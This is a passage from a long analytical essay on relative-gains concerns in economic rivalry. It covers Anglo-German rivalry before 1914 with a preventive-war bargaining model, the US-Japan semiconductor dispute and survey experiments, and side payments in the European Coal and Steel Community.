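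Ding's "diffusion capacity" is a large part of transition capacity. For AI, Ding recommends training many ordinary engineers, perhaps through community colleges, to adapt existing models to particular businesses, and giving small firms and more universities access to computing power.

### Good customers and a public alarm

In 1913 Britain bought about 14% of Germany's exports, more than any other country, and Germany bought more from Britain than any country except India did. London insurers covered much of the German merchant fleet. British shipyards used cheap German steel, and British textile mills bought most of their dyes from German firms.

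This trade became a public grievance partly because of an 1887 law that required foreign goods to carry the name of the country that made them. Parliament hoped to protect the reputation of British products, but shoppers then noticed how many of the things they owned were German. In 1896 the journalist Ernest Edwin Williams published *Made in Germany*, which described, industry by industry, what Britain was losing. Lord Rosebery, prime minister until 1895, took up the theme in his speeches. Samuelson's example of a country that learns to make its partner's exports fits the complaint fairly well, at least for steel, but it leaves out the British firms that gained from cheaper materials.

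The British were just as worried about American goods. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* says that cheap American exports in the 1890s led the press to clamor for tariffs for the first time in 60 years. The politician Joseph Chamberlain began campaigning for them in 1903, but the Liberals, who opposed tariffs, won a landslide in 1906. Britain kept admitting German and American manufactured goods duty-free, although both countries taxed British goods. This open market was the nearest thing to an arrangement for sharing the gains, and both rivals had access to it on the same terms.

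Germany's gains were uneven at home, which affected what it did abroad. Saul (1979) reports that in 1913 average income was 59% of the national average in the main farming region of the north-east and 142% in the region that included Saxony. The landowners of the north-east wanted protection from cheap Russian and American grain, and the industrialists wanted orders for ships. Their parties supported each other's demands, so Germany raised its grain tariffs, which annoyed Russia, and built a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain.

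### The fleet and the settlement with Washington

Foreign trade equaled about 26% of Britain's national product in 1913 and 8% of America's, according to Kennedy's figures in *American economic history* (kwharbaugh, 2005). Britain also imported about four-fifths of its wheat. A country that dependent on trade can tolerate a rival's merchant ships, but a rival's battleships in nearby waters could starve it by cutting off imports.

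Germany began to build such a fleet in 1898, and a law of 1900 doubled the plan to 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the program, didn't expect to match the Royal Navy, but he wanted a fleet that could sink enough British ships, even in defeat, to leave Britain too weak to face its other rivals. He thought Britain would then rather make concessions than fight.

As Germany grew stronger, Britain reduced the number of its other rivals. It allied with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought battleships home from distant stations. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and guns made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. In 1909, after a panic about the pace of German building, the government ordered eight of the new ships rather than the four it had first planned.

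The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in 1912 to negotiate a slower pace of naval building. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a war on the Continent, and Britain refused. By then Germany was already shifting money to its army. In August 1914 Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 13.

The United States built a large navy in the same years, and its quarrels with Britain were at first more dangerous than Germany's. In December 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. A few weeks later the German emperor congratulated the president of the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, on defeating a raid from British territory, and much of the British public's anger turned toward Germany. Britain agreed to arbitration, which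 in 1899 gave it most of the disputed land.

Britain conceded more in the later settlements. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say in any canal across Central America, which left the United States free to build and fortify one in Panama. In 1903 a tribunal settled the border between Alaska and Canada, and its British judge voted with the Americans against the Canadians. Britain then withdrew most of the warships and troops it kept in the region.

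None of these concessions put the British Isles at risk, whereas war with the United States would have endangered Canada and cut off American wheat and cotton. Kennedy counts Britain around 1900 as an example of "imperial overstretch," in which a state's interests and obligations exceed its power to defend them all at once. Settling with the United States, its strongest potential enemy, let Britain concentrate on Germany. This is consistent with Powell's argument that a state's fear of its partner's gains depends on whether the partner could use them in a war.

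Transfers went from Britain, which was falling behind, to the United States, which was pulling ahead, the reverse of a side payment. A declining state often has to accept such terms, which leaves the question of why it sometimes fights instead.

### When a declining state would rather fight

Suppose a declining state and a rising one divide a prize worth 1 each year, such as the benefits of influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize every year from then on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by c in each of those years. The declining state would win with probability p if it fought now and with a lower probability q if it waited a year. Both states value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's.

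With p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, fighting now gives the declining state an expected 0.5 a year. If δ is 0.9, an amount received every year is worth ten times its annual value, so war is worth 5 in total.

Once the rising state is stronger next year, it needs to offer the declining state only what that state could get by fighting then, which is q − c a year. If q is 0.5, that is 0.4 a year, worth 3.6 today. The rising state can also make a concession this year, but it can give at most the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. The best possible peace is therefore worth 4.6 to the declining state, less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

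In general it attacks, whatever the other side offers, when

δ(p − q) > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)

The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its chance of winning fall. The right side is the most the rising state can give the declining state this year beyond what war would bring.

| Chance of winning next year (q) | Value of war now | Value of the best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
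| 0.50 | 5 | 4.6 | War, whatever the rising state offers |
| 0.56 | 5 | 5.1 | Peace, if the rising state gives up at least 86% of this year's prize |
| 0.59 | 5 | 5.4 | Peace, if it gives up at least 59% |

War would leave the two states with a combined 8, compared with 10 under peace. A permanent 60–40 division would give the declining state 6 and the rising state 4, while war would give them 5 and 3. The commitment problem is that the rising state would gladly promise this division today but could insist on 60% for itself by next year. It could do so because the declining state would still do no better by fighting, and no court could enforce the promise.

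Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the problem with a similar model, in which war has a single cost instead of a yearly one. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the other side to attack. Neither state has to be greedy or misjudge the other. Fearon also described how the rising state could avoid war by giving away some of the sources of its future strength. He suggests that the old practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, partly served this purpose.

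Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains wars over a first-strike advantage and over strategic territory. In each case, bargaining fails when power shifts in a single period by more than the surplus from peace. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps what both sides save by not fighting and has much less reason to fight. With the numbers above, it would get q + 0.1 a year instead of q − 0.1, and it would attack only if its chance of winning fell below about 0.34.

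The speed of the shift matters most. In the first version of the model, a fall of more than 5.6 percentage points in a year makes war unavoidable. If the fall is slower than about 1.1 points a year, the declining state keeps the peace without a special concession, as long as its share of the prize matches its chance of winning.

Britain declined more slowly than that. A crude proxy for its chance of winning a war against a rival is its share of the two countries' combined manufacturing. Against Germany, that share fell from 73% to 48% in 33 years, or about 0.8 points a year. Against the United States, it fell from 61% to 30%, or about 0.9 points a year. In the model, Britain has no reason to attack either country, and no British government seriously planned to. Admiral John Fisher did suggest to the king that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbor while it was still small, but the king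 thought the idea mad.

### Germany's fear of Russia

Russia's strength was changing much faster. It had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and was slow to recover, but by 1914 French loans were paying for railways toward the German border. A program adopted that summer would have added nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which would work only if Russia mobilized slowly. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to fight before Russia finished its buildup.

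Germany was pulling ahead of Russia in industry. By Bairoch's figures, Russian industrial output was almost level with Germany's in 1880 but only 56% of it in 1913. The difference in economic gains was a poor guide to German leaders' fears. They were afraid of falling behind Russia because it had more than twice as many people and could borrow the money to arm and move them.

In the model, no concession could prevent war if the fall, spread evenly over three years, totaled at least about 17 points. A general who expected his only workable plan to fail by 1917 could well have believed in a fall that large. If the fall was smaller, preventing war would have required Russia to give something up at once, and Fearon explains why Russia could offer nothing convincing. Russia might have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's main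 ally. But once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one, so Germany could not have relied on the promise.

Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war. At the start of the July 1914 crisis, German leaders supported an Austrian attack on Serbia and hoped that Russia would accept it. When Russia said that it would fight, they suspected a bluff, since a state that did not mean to fight would have said the same. Jagow wrote on July 18 that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because the question would have revealed how far Germany was supporting Austria. Britain gave no clear warning until July 29. Germany was willing to risk war because it feared future Russian strength, and war followed because of misjudgments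 about what other states would do.

### How much trade had to do with it

In *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), Kennedy treated Germany's industrial growth as the deepest cause of its rivalry with Britain. Growth gave Germany the means to challenge Britain's position, which Britain was determined to keep. Kennedy did not mean that merchants pushed for war, and many of them wanted good relations. His argument explains the naval race and Britain's agreements with France and Russia. It explains less about July 1914, when the quarrel was over Serbia, and it doesn't explain why Britain let the United States overtake it by a much wider margin.

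Liberals think trade prevents war by giving states more to lose from fighting, while realists think it makes states vulnerable and therefore eager to seize what they need. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland tries to settle this argument by looking at what states expect from future trade (reviewed in Snyder 2015, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*). He argues that a state that relies on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue. If it expects others to cut it off from markets and raw materials, it has more reason to start a crisis while it is still strong. The Law & Liberty review *How should we assess the democratic way of war on Memorial Day?* describes a state that expects to be cut off as choosing war as the lesser evil, because exclusion would leave it weak and open to coercion.

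Copeland's theory points to Germany's growing dependence on imported food and ore before 1914, when Russia, France and the United States had high tariffs and British politicians were debating a closed imperial market. German fears about future trade were real, but trade was booming in 1913, and Britain was still Germany's best customer and still charged no duty on German manufactures. To explain the war, Copeland has to show that German leaders were much more pessimistic about trade than the figures warranted. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, repeat Snyder's criticism that the theory does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Without that link, it is easy to find pessimism in any government that went to war.

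Models of preventive war usually predict that the leading country attacks the one catching up, but in 1941 Japan attacked the West. To explain this, Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014) argue in *Growth, Import Dependence and War* that a country dependent on imported strategic goods may strike first if its rivals could blockade it. Germany was vulnerable to a blockade, and Britain imposed one within months of the war's start. But fear of a blockade seems a weak motive for Germany to go to war in 1914, because war with Britain was the surest way to bring one about, and German leaders hoped that Britain would stay out.

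Other scholars think trade had little to do with the outbreak of the war. Gartzke and Lupu (2011), in *Economic Interdependence and the First World War*, a draft of an argument they published the following year, point out that the countries with the closest economic ties had settled a series of crises without fighting. Germany and France, for instance, came to terms after both of their disputes over Morocco, in 1905 and 1911. The war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were much less involved in world trade, and spread through alliances. On this account, trade restrained the states that had enough of it, but they were drawn into the war by their alliances with states that traded too little to be restrained.

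This account is weakest on Germany and Russia. Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913 and was the largest buyer of its exports, yet German generals still wanted to fight before 1917. Trade on that scale raised the economic cost of a war but did not reduce their fear of Russia's army.

Germany's fear of Russia therefore mattered more for the outbreak of the war than Britain's fear of Germany. The rivalry between Britain and Germany had been cooling since 1912, and in June 1914 the two governments initialed an agreement on a long-standing dispute, the railway that German firms were building to Baghdad. But Britain's fear helped widen the war. When Germany invaded Belgium on its way to France, the British cabinet concluded that it could not allow Germany to dominate the Continent. Although Germany was Britain's second-largest export market, Britain declared war on August 4.

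## The United States and Japan: a technology dispute between allies

In the 1980s Japanese firms took markets from American industry, much as German firms had taken them from British industry a century earlier. Unlike Britain, the United States was also its rival's military protector, and the dispute never went beyond tariffs, quotas and bad feeling. Both economies grew between 1980 and 1990, the American by well over a third and the Japanese by more than half.

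Memory chips caused the most alarm. American firms had invented the DRAM, the chip that holds the data a computer is working on, and according to the National Academies they had about 90% of the market in the late 1970s. By 1984–85 they had less than 10%. Japanese electronics firms could raise money more cheaply, so they built factories during slumps and then cut prices sharply. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, stopped making them in 1985. A year later Japanese firms passed American ones in total semiconductor sales, and by 1988 they had about half the world market.

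In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the American military was coming to depend on foreign chips for its weapons. When the Japanese firm Fujitsu tried to buy most of Fairchild, a California chipmaker, the secretaries of commerce and defense objected, and Fujitsu withdrew. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, an oil-services company with French roots, and that ownership had caused little concern.

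### The chip agreement and the tariffs

The two governments signed the Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986, partly to settle American firms' accusations that their Japanese rivals were dumping, or selling abroad below cost. Washington suspended its antidumping cases, and in return each Japanese firm accepted a minimum price, which the US Commerce Department calculated from that firm's costs. Tokyo also promised to monitor prices in other countries, so that American buyers could not avoid the minimums by purchasing elsewhere.

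The other part dealt with market share. In a confidential side letter, Tokyo acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, up from less than 10%. Washington treated this as a commitment, but Tokyo insisted it had only acknowledged the expectation.

In April 1987 President Ronald Reagan decided that Japan was keeping neither part of its semiconductor agreement with the United States and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, mainly computers, color televisions and power tools. That was less than half a percent of what Japan sold to the United States that year. Reagan lifted some of the tariffs within months, after Japanese chip prices in other countries rose, but the rest stayed until 1991.

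The price floor mostly backfired. Few American firms still made DRAMs, so the higher prices went largely to Japanese producers, who earned very large profits in 1988 while American computer makers struggled to get enough memory. Samsung and other South Korean firms used the high prices to break into the market. European countries, whose firms also had to pay more, complained to the GATT, which ruled against the monitoring of prices outside the United States. If the agreement was meant as a side payment to the United States, this half of it, the price floor, did the opposite by moving money from American buyers to Japanese producers.

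The market-share half of the first agreement came closer to a side payment. A second agreement, in 1991, included the 20% figure in its text and dropped the company-by-company price floors. The foreign share reached 20% at the end of 1992. By 1993 American firms had regained the lead in world chip sales, mainly because of microprocessors. The two governments let the target lapse in 1996.

### How growth came to look like defeat

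Amelia Porges, a former lawyer in the Office of the US Trade Representative, describes 1989 as the year when "revisionist" views of Japan became respectable in Washington. Revisionists held that Japan's economy worked by different rules and would not open up through ordinary trade talks. In a Harris poll that year, about two-thirds of Americans called Japan's economy a more serious threat than the Soviet military, and about a fifth said the reverse. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, argued that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power.

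Americans were alarmed as much by where Japan seemed to be heading as by its position at the time. According to Equitable Growth's *The United States Economy Today in the Transpacific Mirror* (2014), economists in the late 1980s saw a clear Japanese edge across a broad range of high-tech industries, and Japan was growing much faster than Western countries had at the same level of productivity.

In 1990 Robert Reich, a Harvard political economist who later became secretary of labor, asked several audiences whether they would prefer a future in which the American economy grew by 25% over the next ten years and Japan's by 75%, or one in which the American economy grew by 10% and Japan's by 10.3%. The economists chose the first, but most people in the other groups, which included students, business executives, investment bankers and senior State Department officials, chose the second.

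Japan's economy was a little over half the size of America's at the time, so we can calculate the outcome of each scenario. In the table, the American economy in 1990 is 100.

| | United States | Japan | Japan relative to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Reich's first future, 2000 | 125 | 93 | 74% |
| Reich's second future, 2000 | 110 | 58 | 53% |
| What happened, 2000 | about 140 | about 60 | about 43% |

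Even in the first future, Japan's economy would have remained a quarter smaller than that of the United States. The second would have left the average American slightly poorer, because the US population grew by 13% in the 1990s and output would have grown by only 10%. By Grieco's formula, someone who compared percentage gains would choose the second future if k, the sensitivity to gaps, was above about 0.3. Someone who compared gains in dollars would need a k of nearly 0.8. The respondents probably did neither calculation, and the question gave only growth rates, which made Japan's lead look larger than it would have in dollars.

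Reich's audiences were not a random sample, but a national poll by the *Wall Street Journal* and NBC News that summer found a similar preference. In the poll, 86% of Americans preferred slower growth in both countries to faster growth in both if the faster growth meant Japan would take the lead.

### Three decisions in Washington

People may tell pollsters that they would give up growth to stay ahead, but their government may not act on that preference. Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examines three decisions in which officials in the George H. W. Bush administration had to choose between the two.

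The first was the FSX, a fighter plane that Japan had wanted to build by itself. The Pentagon persuaded Tokyo to develop it jointly with General Dynamics, based on the American F-16, and the two governments signed an agreement in late 1988. The Pentagon thought this was a good deal for the alliance, but officials at the Commerce Department and many members of Congress feared that the F-16's technology would help Japan build airliners. Aircraft were one of the few industries in which the United States still had a large trade surplus. In 1989 Bush reopened the agreement. Japan had to guarantee American firms about 40% of the production work and accept limits on its access to the software that controlled the plane. The project then went ahead.

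The second decision concerned satellites. The Japanese government bought satellites from Japanese firms to build up the industry, although American satellites were better and cheaper. Super 301, a procedure Congress created in 1988, required the president's trade representative to name the most harmful foreign trade barriers and threaten sanctions. In 1989 the trade representative named Japan's satellite policy. In June 1990 Japan agreed to open bidding for all satellites except those built for research. Sato, Kosuge and van Fenema (1999) note that the understanding was not legally binding, but that Japan substantially kept to it and the United States imposed no sanctions.

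The third was high-definition television (HDTV). Japan's public broadcaster had a working system, and American electronics firms asked Washington for more than a billion dollars in loans and grants to catch up. They argued that HDTV would create demand for future chips and displays. The Pentagon's research agency was sympathetic, and the Economic Policy Institute (1989) called the agency's efforts to stop the losses in semiconductor manufacturing and HDTV unprecedented in American history. The White House refused the firms' request and left the matter to the market.

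So Washington acted to protect its position relative to Japan on satellites, did so partly on the fighter, and did not on HDTV. Mastanduno found that officials worried about Japan's gains in all three cases, and Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, quote his conclusion that there were "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the policy process. He explained the different outcomes by domestic politics. The worry became policy only where the institutions in charge, and the economic beliefs of the people running them, allowed it. Super 301 forced the trade representative to act, and opening a foreign market suited officials who believed in free trade. A subsidy for HDTV conflicted with the same beliefs, and Bush's economic advisers were able to block it. The outcome on the fighter was mixed because the Pentagon and the State Department had negotiated the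 agreement before the trade officials gained a real say.

The satellite case is weaker evidence of concern about relative gains than it looks, because a government that cared only about absolute gains would also have pushed to open Japan's market, which brought American firms more sales. The fighter case is better evidence, because the critics were willing to risk losing a deal that brought the United States work and kept Japan tied to American equipment. Liberman disputes earlier studies that claimed to find governments acting on relative gains.

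The television case suggests that the fear could be misplaced. Cynthia Beltz, then at the American Enterprise Institute, argued that governments plan commercial technology badly because success depends on factors such as consumers' taste for products that do not exist yet. In 1990 an American company showed that it could broadcast HDTV digitally, which made the analog Japanese system look outdated before many people had bought it. If Washington had paid American firms in 1989 to catch up with Japan, they might have copied the analog system.

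In *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship*, Mastanduno (1998) later explained why the government was so divided. During the Cold War, America's main economic challengers were its security allies. The State and Defense Departments had long put the alliance first and were unsympathetic to complaints about unfair trade. Industry therefore went to Congress, which strengthened the Commerce Department and the trade representative, and by the end of the 1980s the two groups of agencies were in open conflict.

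### What people say when researchers change the terms

Reich's question was a flawed measure of k because it changed the American and Japanese gains at the same time and named a country that his audiences already resented. Later researchers used survey experiments, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question and comparing their answers.

In *Motivations for choice*, David Rousseau asked students at four American universities and members of the Virginia public about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner. Respondents supported the agreement more when the partner was Russia or Canada than when it was China or Japan. Japan was an ally and Russia a recent enemy, so respondents seem to have been thinking more about economic competition than about war.

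Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) described twelve hypothetical trade relationships to Americans, varying who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. A sizable share of respondents answered as realists would. They were most willing to restrict trade when the United States was losing ground to a partner that was both wealthy and hostile. By that result, Japan in the 1980s was a middling case because it was rich but friendly.

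In December 2013, Mutz and Kim asked 2,350 Americans from a representative panel about a trade policy and varied its effect on jobs (*The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, 2017). Support was 69% higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. When the United States gained, average support on a four-point scale was almost the same whether the partner also gained jobs or lost them (2.78 and 2.74). These averages combine two groups with opposite preferences, so they don't show that the public cares only about absolute gains. People who liked social hierarchy more than the median respondent preferred the version in which foreigners lost jobs, as did the half of the sample who had earlier said that trade helps other countries' employment and hurts America's. Many of the rest preferred the version in which both sides gained.

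Mutz and Kim also found that respondents judged the American gain from a policy to be smaller when the other country gained as well, even though the policy created the same number of American jobs. The success of a partner such as Japan can therefore make people underestimate their own country's absolute gain, regardless of how much they care about the gap between the two countries.

Yeung and Quek objected that this experiment mixed two reactions that might cancel out. A policy that takes jobs from foreigners improves America's relative position, but it also hurts people, which many respondents dislike. In August 2018, during the US–China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through an online labor market. One group considered removing import limits, which would benefit both countries, and another considered imposing them, which would benefit Americans and harm the trading partner. Within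 each group, some respondents also read that the partner's gain or loss would be larger than the American gain. Respondents rated their support on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Proposal | Partner | Support without the extra information | Support after reading that the partner gains or loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, both gain | China | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Remove limits, both gain | Unnamed country | 4.9 | 4.6 |
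| Impose limits, partner loses | China | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Impose limits, partner loses | Unnamed country | 3.4 | 2.6 |

A larger gain for China lowered support for opening trade by 0.71 points, while a larger gain for an unnamed country lowered it by 0.29, which might be chance. That fits Grieco's view that k depends on who the partner is. But respondents who read that China would gain more still supported the policy on average, with a mean above the midpoint of 3. They also turned against trade limits that would harm China more than they helped Americans, even during a trade war, so people who want to gain more than a rival do not necessarily want to harm it.

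Another survey experiment, *Fair Play?* (2020), suggests that some of what looks like concern for relative position is concern for fairness. Americans most liked trade deals in which both sides gave and received equally, although their sense of fairness was biased toward their own country. Such a public might have accepted Japan's success more easily if Japan's market had been visibly open.

In the experiments, people cared moderately about gaps between countries' gains. They cared more when the other country was a rival, and the concern was concentrated in part of the public. Reich's audiences seemed to care much more than that. His question made the tradeoff stark, and in 1990 it was about Japan, which American politicians and magazines had been warning about for years.

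### Why the dispute stayed peaceful

In *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), George Friedman and Meredith LeBard predicted that the United States and Japan would fight over markets and sea lanes once they no longer shared a Soviet enemy. No war followed, for several possible reasons.

Japan had the industry to become a major military power but had not built the forces. It spent about 1% of its output on defense, had no nuclear weapons, and hosted about 50,000 American troops. Porges describes a postwar bargain in which the United States would be Japan's protector and main export market. Under that bargain, Japanese gains in chips posed little military threat to Americans. By Powell's argument, k should be low in those conditions, and American officials did argue far more about jobs, technology and prestige than about a Japanese attack.

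Japan's most likely way to turn its gains into power was to withhold its chips. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that American missiles needed Japanese chips for their accuracy and that Japan could shift the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead. This threat to use a chokepoint caused a stir in Washington, but the Japanese government never adopted it. Japan depended on the United States for its safety and for more than a third of its export sales, so cutting off chips would have put both at risk.

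The same dependence made Japan willing to compromise. It had limited its car exports to the United States since 1981, it accepted the chip agreement, and it covered a growing part of the cost of American bases. It also contributed about $13 billion during the Gulf War of 1990–91. These concessions never satisfied Congress, but Japan, which was gaining more, did give something up, and the alliance gave both governments regular occasions to bargain over how much.

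Japan's slowdown, the other common explanation, can't explain why the dispute was peaceful in the 1980s, when Japan was at its strongest. It does explain why Americans stopped worrying about being overtaken, since Japanese share prices began to collapse in 1990 and the economy grew by less than 15% over the whole decade. The quarrels also continued after the boom. In 1995 Washington threatened 100% tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, and the two governments settled just before the deadline. The Cato Institute reports that Japanese officials boasted of having refused to accept specific market-share figures, and that American carmakers had not offered right-hand-drive cars in Japan until two years earlier.

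Mastanduno finds that by the mid-1990s Americans had regained their belief in U.S. economic superiority, which helped the Clinton administration make trade policy serve the alliance again. On Ding's account, the United States had stayed ahead all along because it used computers more widely than Japan did. American confidence returned early enough that the dispute does not show how the two allies would have got along without the Soviet Union if Japan had become much richer and the United States relatively poorer.

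The case is therefore little evidence about how rivals without an alliance would behave. Japan had a protector, a shared enemy, a large export market to lose and then a long slump, and the case can't show whether any one of these would have been enough on its own to contain the dispute. Japan's concessions are also a poor guide, because a state that provides its own defense has less reason to accept a price floor set by a foreign government or a ceiling on its exports. It could see the same demands as an attempt to hold it down and respond by building the chips, ships and missiles it would need to refuse them.

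## European coal and steel: sharing control of the industries behind a rivalry

Japan made its concessions to a country that defended it, but France and West Germany had no such relationship in 1950. They had fought three wars in seventy years, and each had used its coal and steel to arm against the other. On May 9, 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that the two countries put both industries under a common authority. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and the six signed a treaty in Paris in April 1951. The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) began work in 1952 and lasted fifty years.

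### The problem in 1950

French steelmakers had plenty of iron ore in Lorraine but too little coking coal, which blast furnaces need. They got much of their supply from the Ruhr, in West Germany. After the Second World War the Allies capped German steel output, and in 1949 they set up an International Authority for the Ruhr to supervise the region's production. Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, counted on both arrangements to hold back German steel so that French steelmakers could expand using Ruhr coal.

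The United States was losing interest in keeping Germany weak. Poelmans, in *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*, attributes this to Europe's slow recovery and the fear that hungry Germans would turn to the Soviet Union. Washington raised the limits on German industry in 1947 and wanted to raise the steel limit again. In September 1949 the Western allies asked France to bring a permanent solution for German coal and steel to a conference in London on May 10, 1950. Monnet expected the Americans to raise or abolish the limit if France arrived without a proposal, so he drafted the plan that Schuman announced the evening before the conference.

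West Germany accepted quickly. The plan replaced controls that bound only Germany with rules that would also bind France, and it brought West Germany closer to full sovereignty. German industry was going to recover anyway, which limited what France could gain by refusing. Schlie (2020), in *The Schuman plan from today's perspective*, observes that the merger served French economic interests as well as the hope of a united Europe.

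France also faced a commitment problem, since nobody could make a recovered Germany honor a promise to keep selling coal to France and not use its steel for weapons. West Germany eased this problem much as Fearon suggests, by giving up exclusive control of its heavy industry.

### How the Community worked

A nine-member High Authority ran the Community, with Monnet as its first president. It decided by majority vote, and its decisions bound firms directly, without approval from any national parliament. It could fine firms that broke the rules, block investments that relied on illegal subsidies and refuse mergers that would dominate the market. In a "manifest crisis" of overproduction, it could set production quotas.

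Monnet wanted the High Authority to be highly independent. According to *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007), the Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to keep it in check, and important measures, including declaring a crisis, needed the Council's assent. A court settled disputes among governments, firms and the High Authority, and an assembly of national parliamentarians supervised the Authority.

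The common market for coal, iron ore and scrap opened in February 1953, and steel followed in May. Governments had to drop import and export duties, quotas and currency restrictions on these goods. Firms had to publish their prices and charge every buyer in the Community on the same terms, so a Ruhr mine could no longer openly charge a French steelworks more than a German one. Railways had to stop charging more for foreign coal and steel. Alter and Steinberg report that no tariffs or quotas were protecting these markets at the time, so much of the opening was symbolic.

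From January 1953, the High Authority paid for its work with a levy on coal and steel output, which reached 0.9% of the value of output that summer. According to ECSC (1954), the Community's second general report, the levy freed the High Authority from depending on government subsidies. Backed by this income, the High Authority borrowed $100 million from the United States in 1954 and lent it to firms that were modernizing.

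### Paying the high-cost mines

Belgium had the most to fear from a common market in coal. An American report of May 1950 (republished by CVCE, 2002) found that some Belgian coal cost up to 70% more to produce than coal in neighboring countries. Belgium's mines were the deepest in Europe, reaching 5,100 feet, and its labor was expensive. Another CVCE document puts the cost of a day's work, including employers' social contributions, at 324 Belgian francs in Belgium and 229 in West Germany.

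The treaty let the Belgian government keep its coal market separate during a five-year transition. The High Authority could not make Belgium cut its coal output by more than about 3% a year unless production was falling across the whole Community. German and Dutch mines, which had lower costs, paid a special levy that went mostly to Belgian mines. The levy could not exceed 1.5% of their sales in its first year, and the ceiling fell each year after that. The Belgian government had to add at least as much.

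The money let Belgian mines cut their prices to roughly the costs expected by the end of the transition. It also helped Belgian steelworks buy coal at prices that let them compete, though never below the price of coke from the Ruhr, and covered 80% of the price gap on Belgian coal that the High Authority wanted exported to other members. J. Martens, a Belgian inspector of mines, recorded these export payments month by month in *L'industrie charbonnière belge dans la C.E.C.A*. They totalled about 221 million francs, or $4.4 million, on 2 million tonnes of coal from October 1954 to March 1955. That is about 112 francs a tonne, so Belgian mines were cutting their export prices by about 140 francs a tonne and bearing 28 francs of the cut themselves.

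Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to the side payment in the two-country example. Belgium had good reason to trust that the payments would continue. A treaty fixed the terms, and the High Authority collected the money directly from the mines, so the German parliament did not have to vote for it each year. Belgium also had to rely on the payments for only five years. The mine owners still sued the High Authority over the prices it set and the way it shared out the payments. The European Court of Justice decided the case in *Fédération Charbonnière de Belgique v High Authority* (1956).

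### Paying the workers

Opening the market would close some mines and steelworks, so the treaty also created a fund for workers who lost their jobs. A government had to apply for the money and normally contribute at least as much itself. The fund paid allowances while workers looked for new jobs and helped with retraining and moving costs. By the 1960s the allowance could reach 90% of a worker's old wage, and some workers who took a lower-paid job received compensation for the difference.

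Over the first seven years, the fund granted $42.5 million for about 110,000 workers, or nearly $390 each before governments added their share, according to *The High Authority has enabled 110 000 workers to be retrained* (1960), an article in the Community's monthly bulletin. In the table, the aid shares by country come from that article and the output shares come from Poelmans.

| | Share of Community coal output, 1957 | Share of steel output, 1957 | Workers covered by March 1960 | Share of the aid |
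|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 60% | 47% | 57,700 | 42% |
| France | 23% | 24% | 6,700 | 4% |
| Belgium | 12% | 11% | 25,700 | 26% |
| Italy | 0.5% | 11% | 18,900 | 28% |

The levy was charged on output, so the first two columns roughly show who paid it. Belgium and Italy received far more than they contributed. West Germany received somewhat less than it contributed, although more than half of the workers were German. France, whose government had proposed the Community, received very little and became one of the main contributors to its workers' fund.

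A later article in the bulletin, *Readaptation contributes to the redeployment of 56 500 workers* (1965), counts another 56,500 workers helped after 1960. The fund reached 82% of redundant miners in Belgium and 86.5% in France, but no more than half of redundant workers in West Germany, where many found new jobs without help.

*Study of the European Communities' Re-adaptation Aids* (Rees and Thomas, 1988), written for the European Commission, concluded that the aid had eased the closures very significantly at a modest cost, though it described its evidence on cost as impressionistic. The Community often paid much less than half of the cost, and sometimes only about 10% in the coal industries of Belgium, West Germany and Britain after 1979. Training and moving allowances had little effect when unemployment was high, because there were few jobs to train for or move to.

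### Sharing the work instead of the money

The European Space Agency (ESA), founded by ten countries in 1975 and now with 23 members, shares gains differently. Under its rule of geographical return, a country's firms receive contracts in proportion to what its government pays in. If a government contributes €100 million and its firms win €92 million of work, its return ratio is 0.92. Ratios run between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*.

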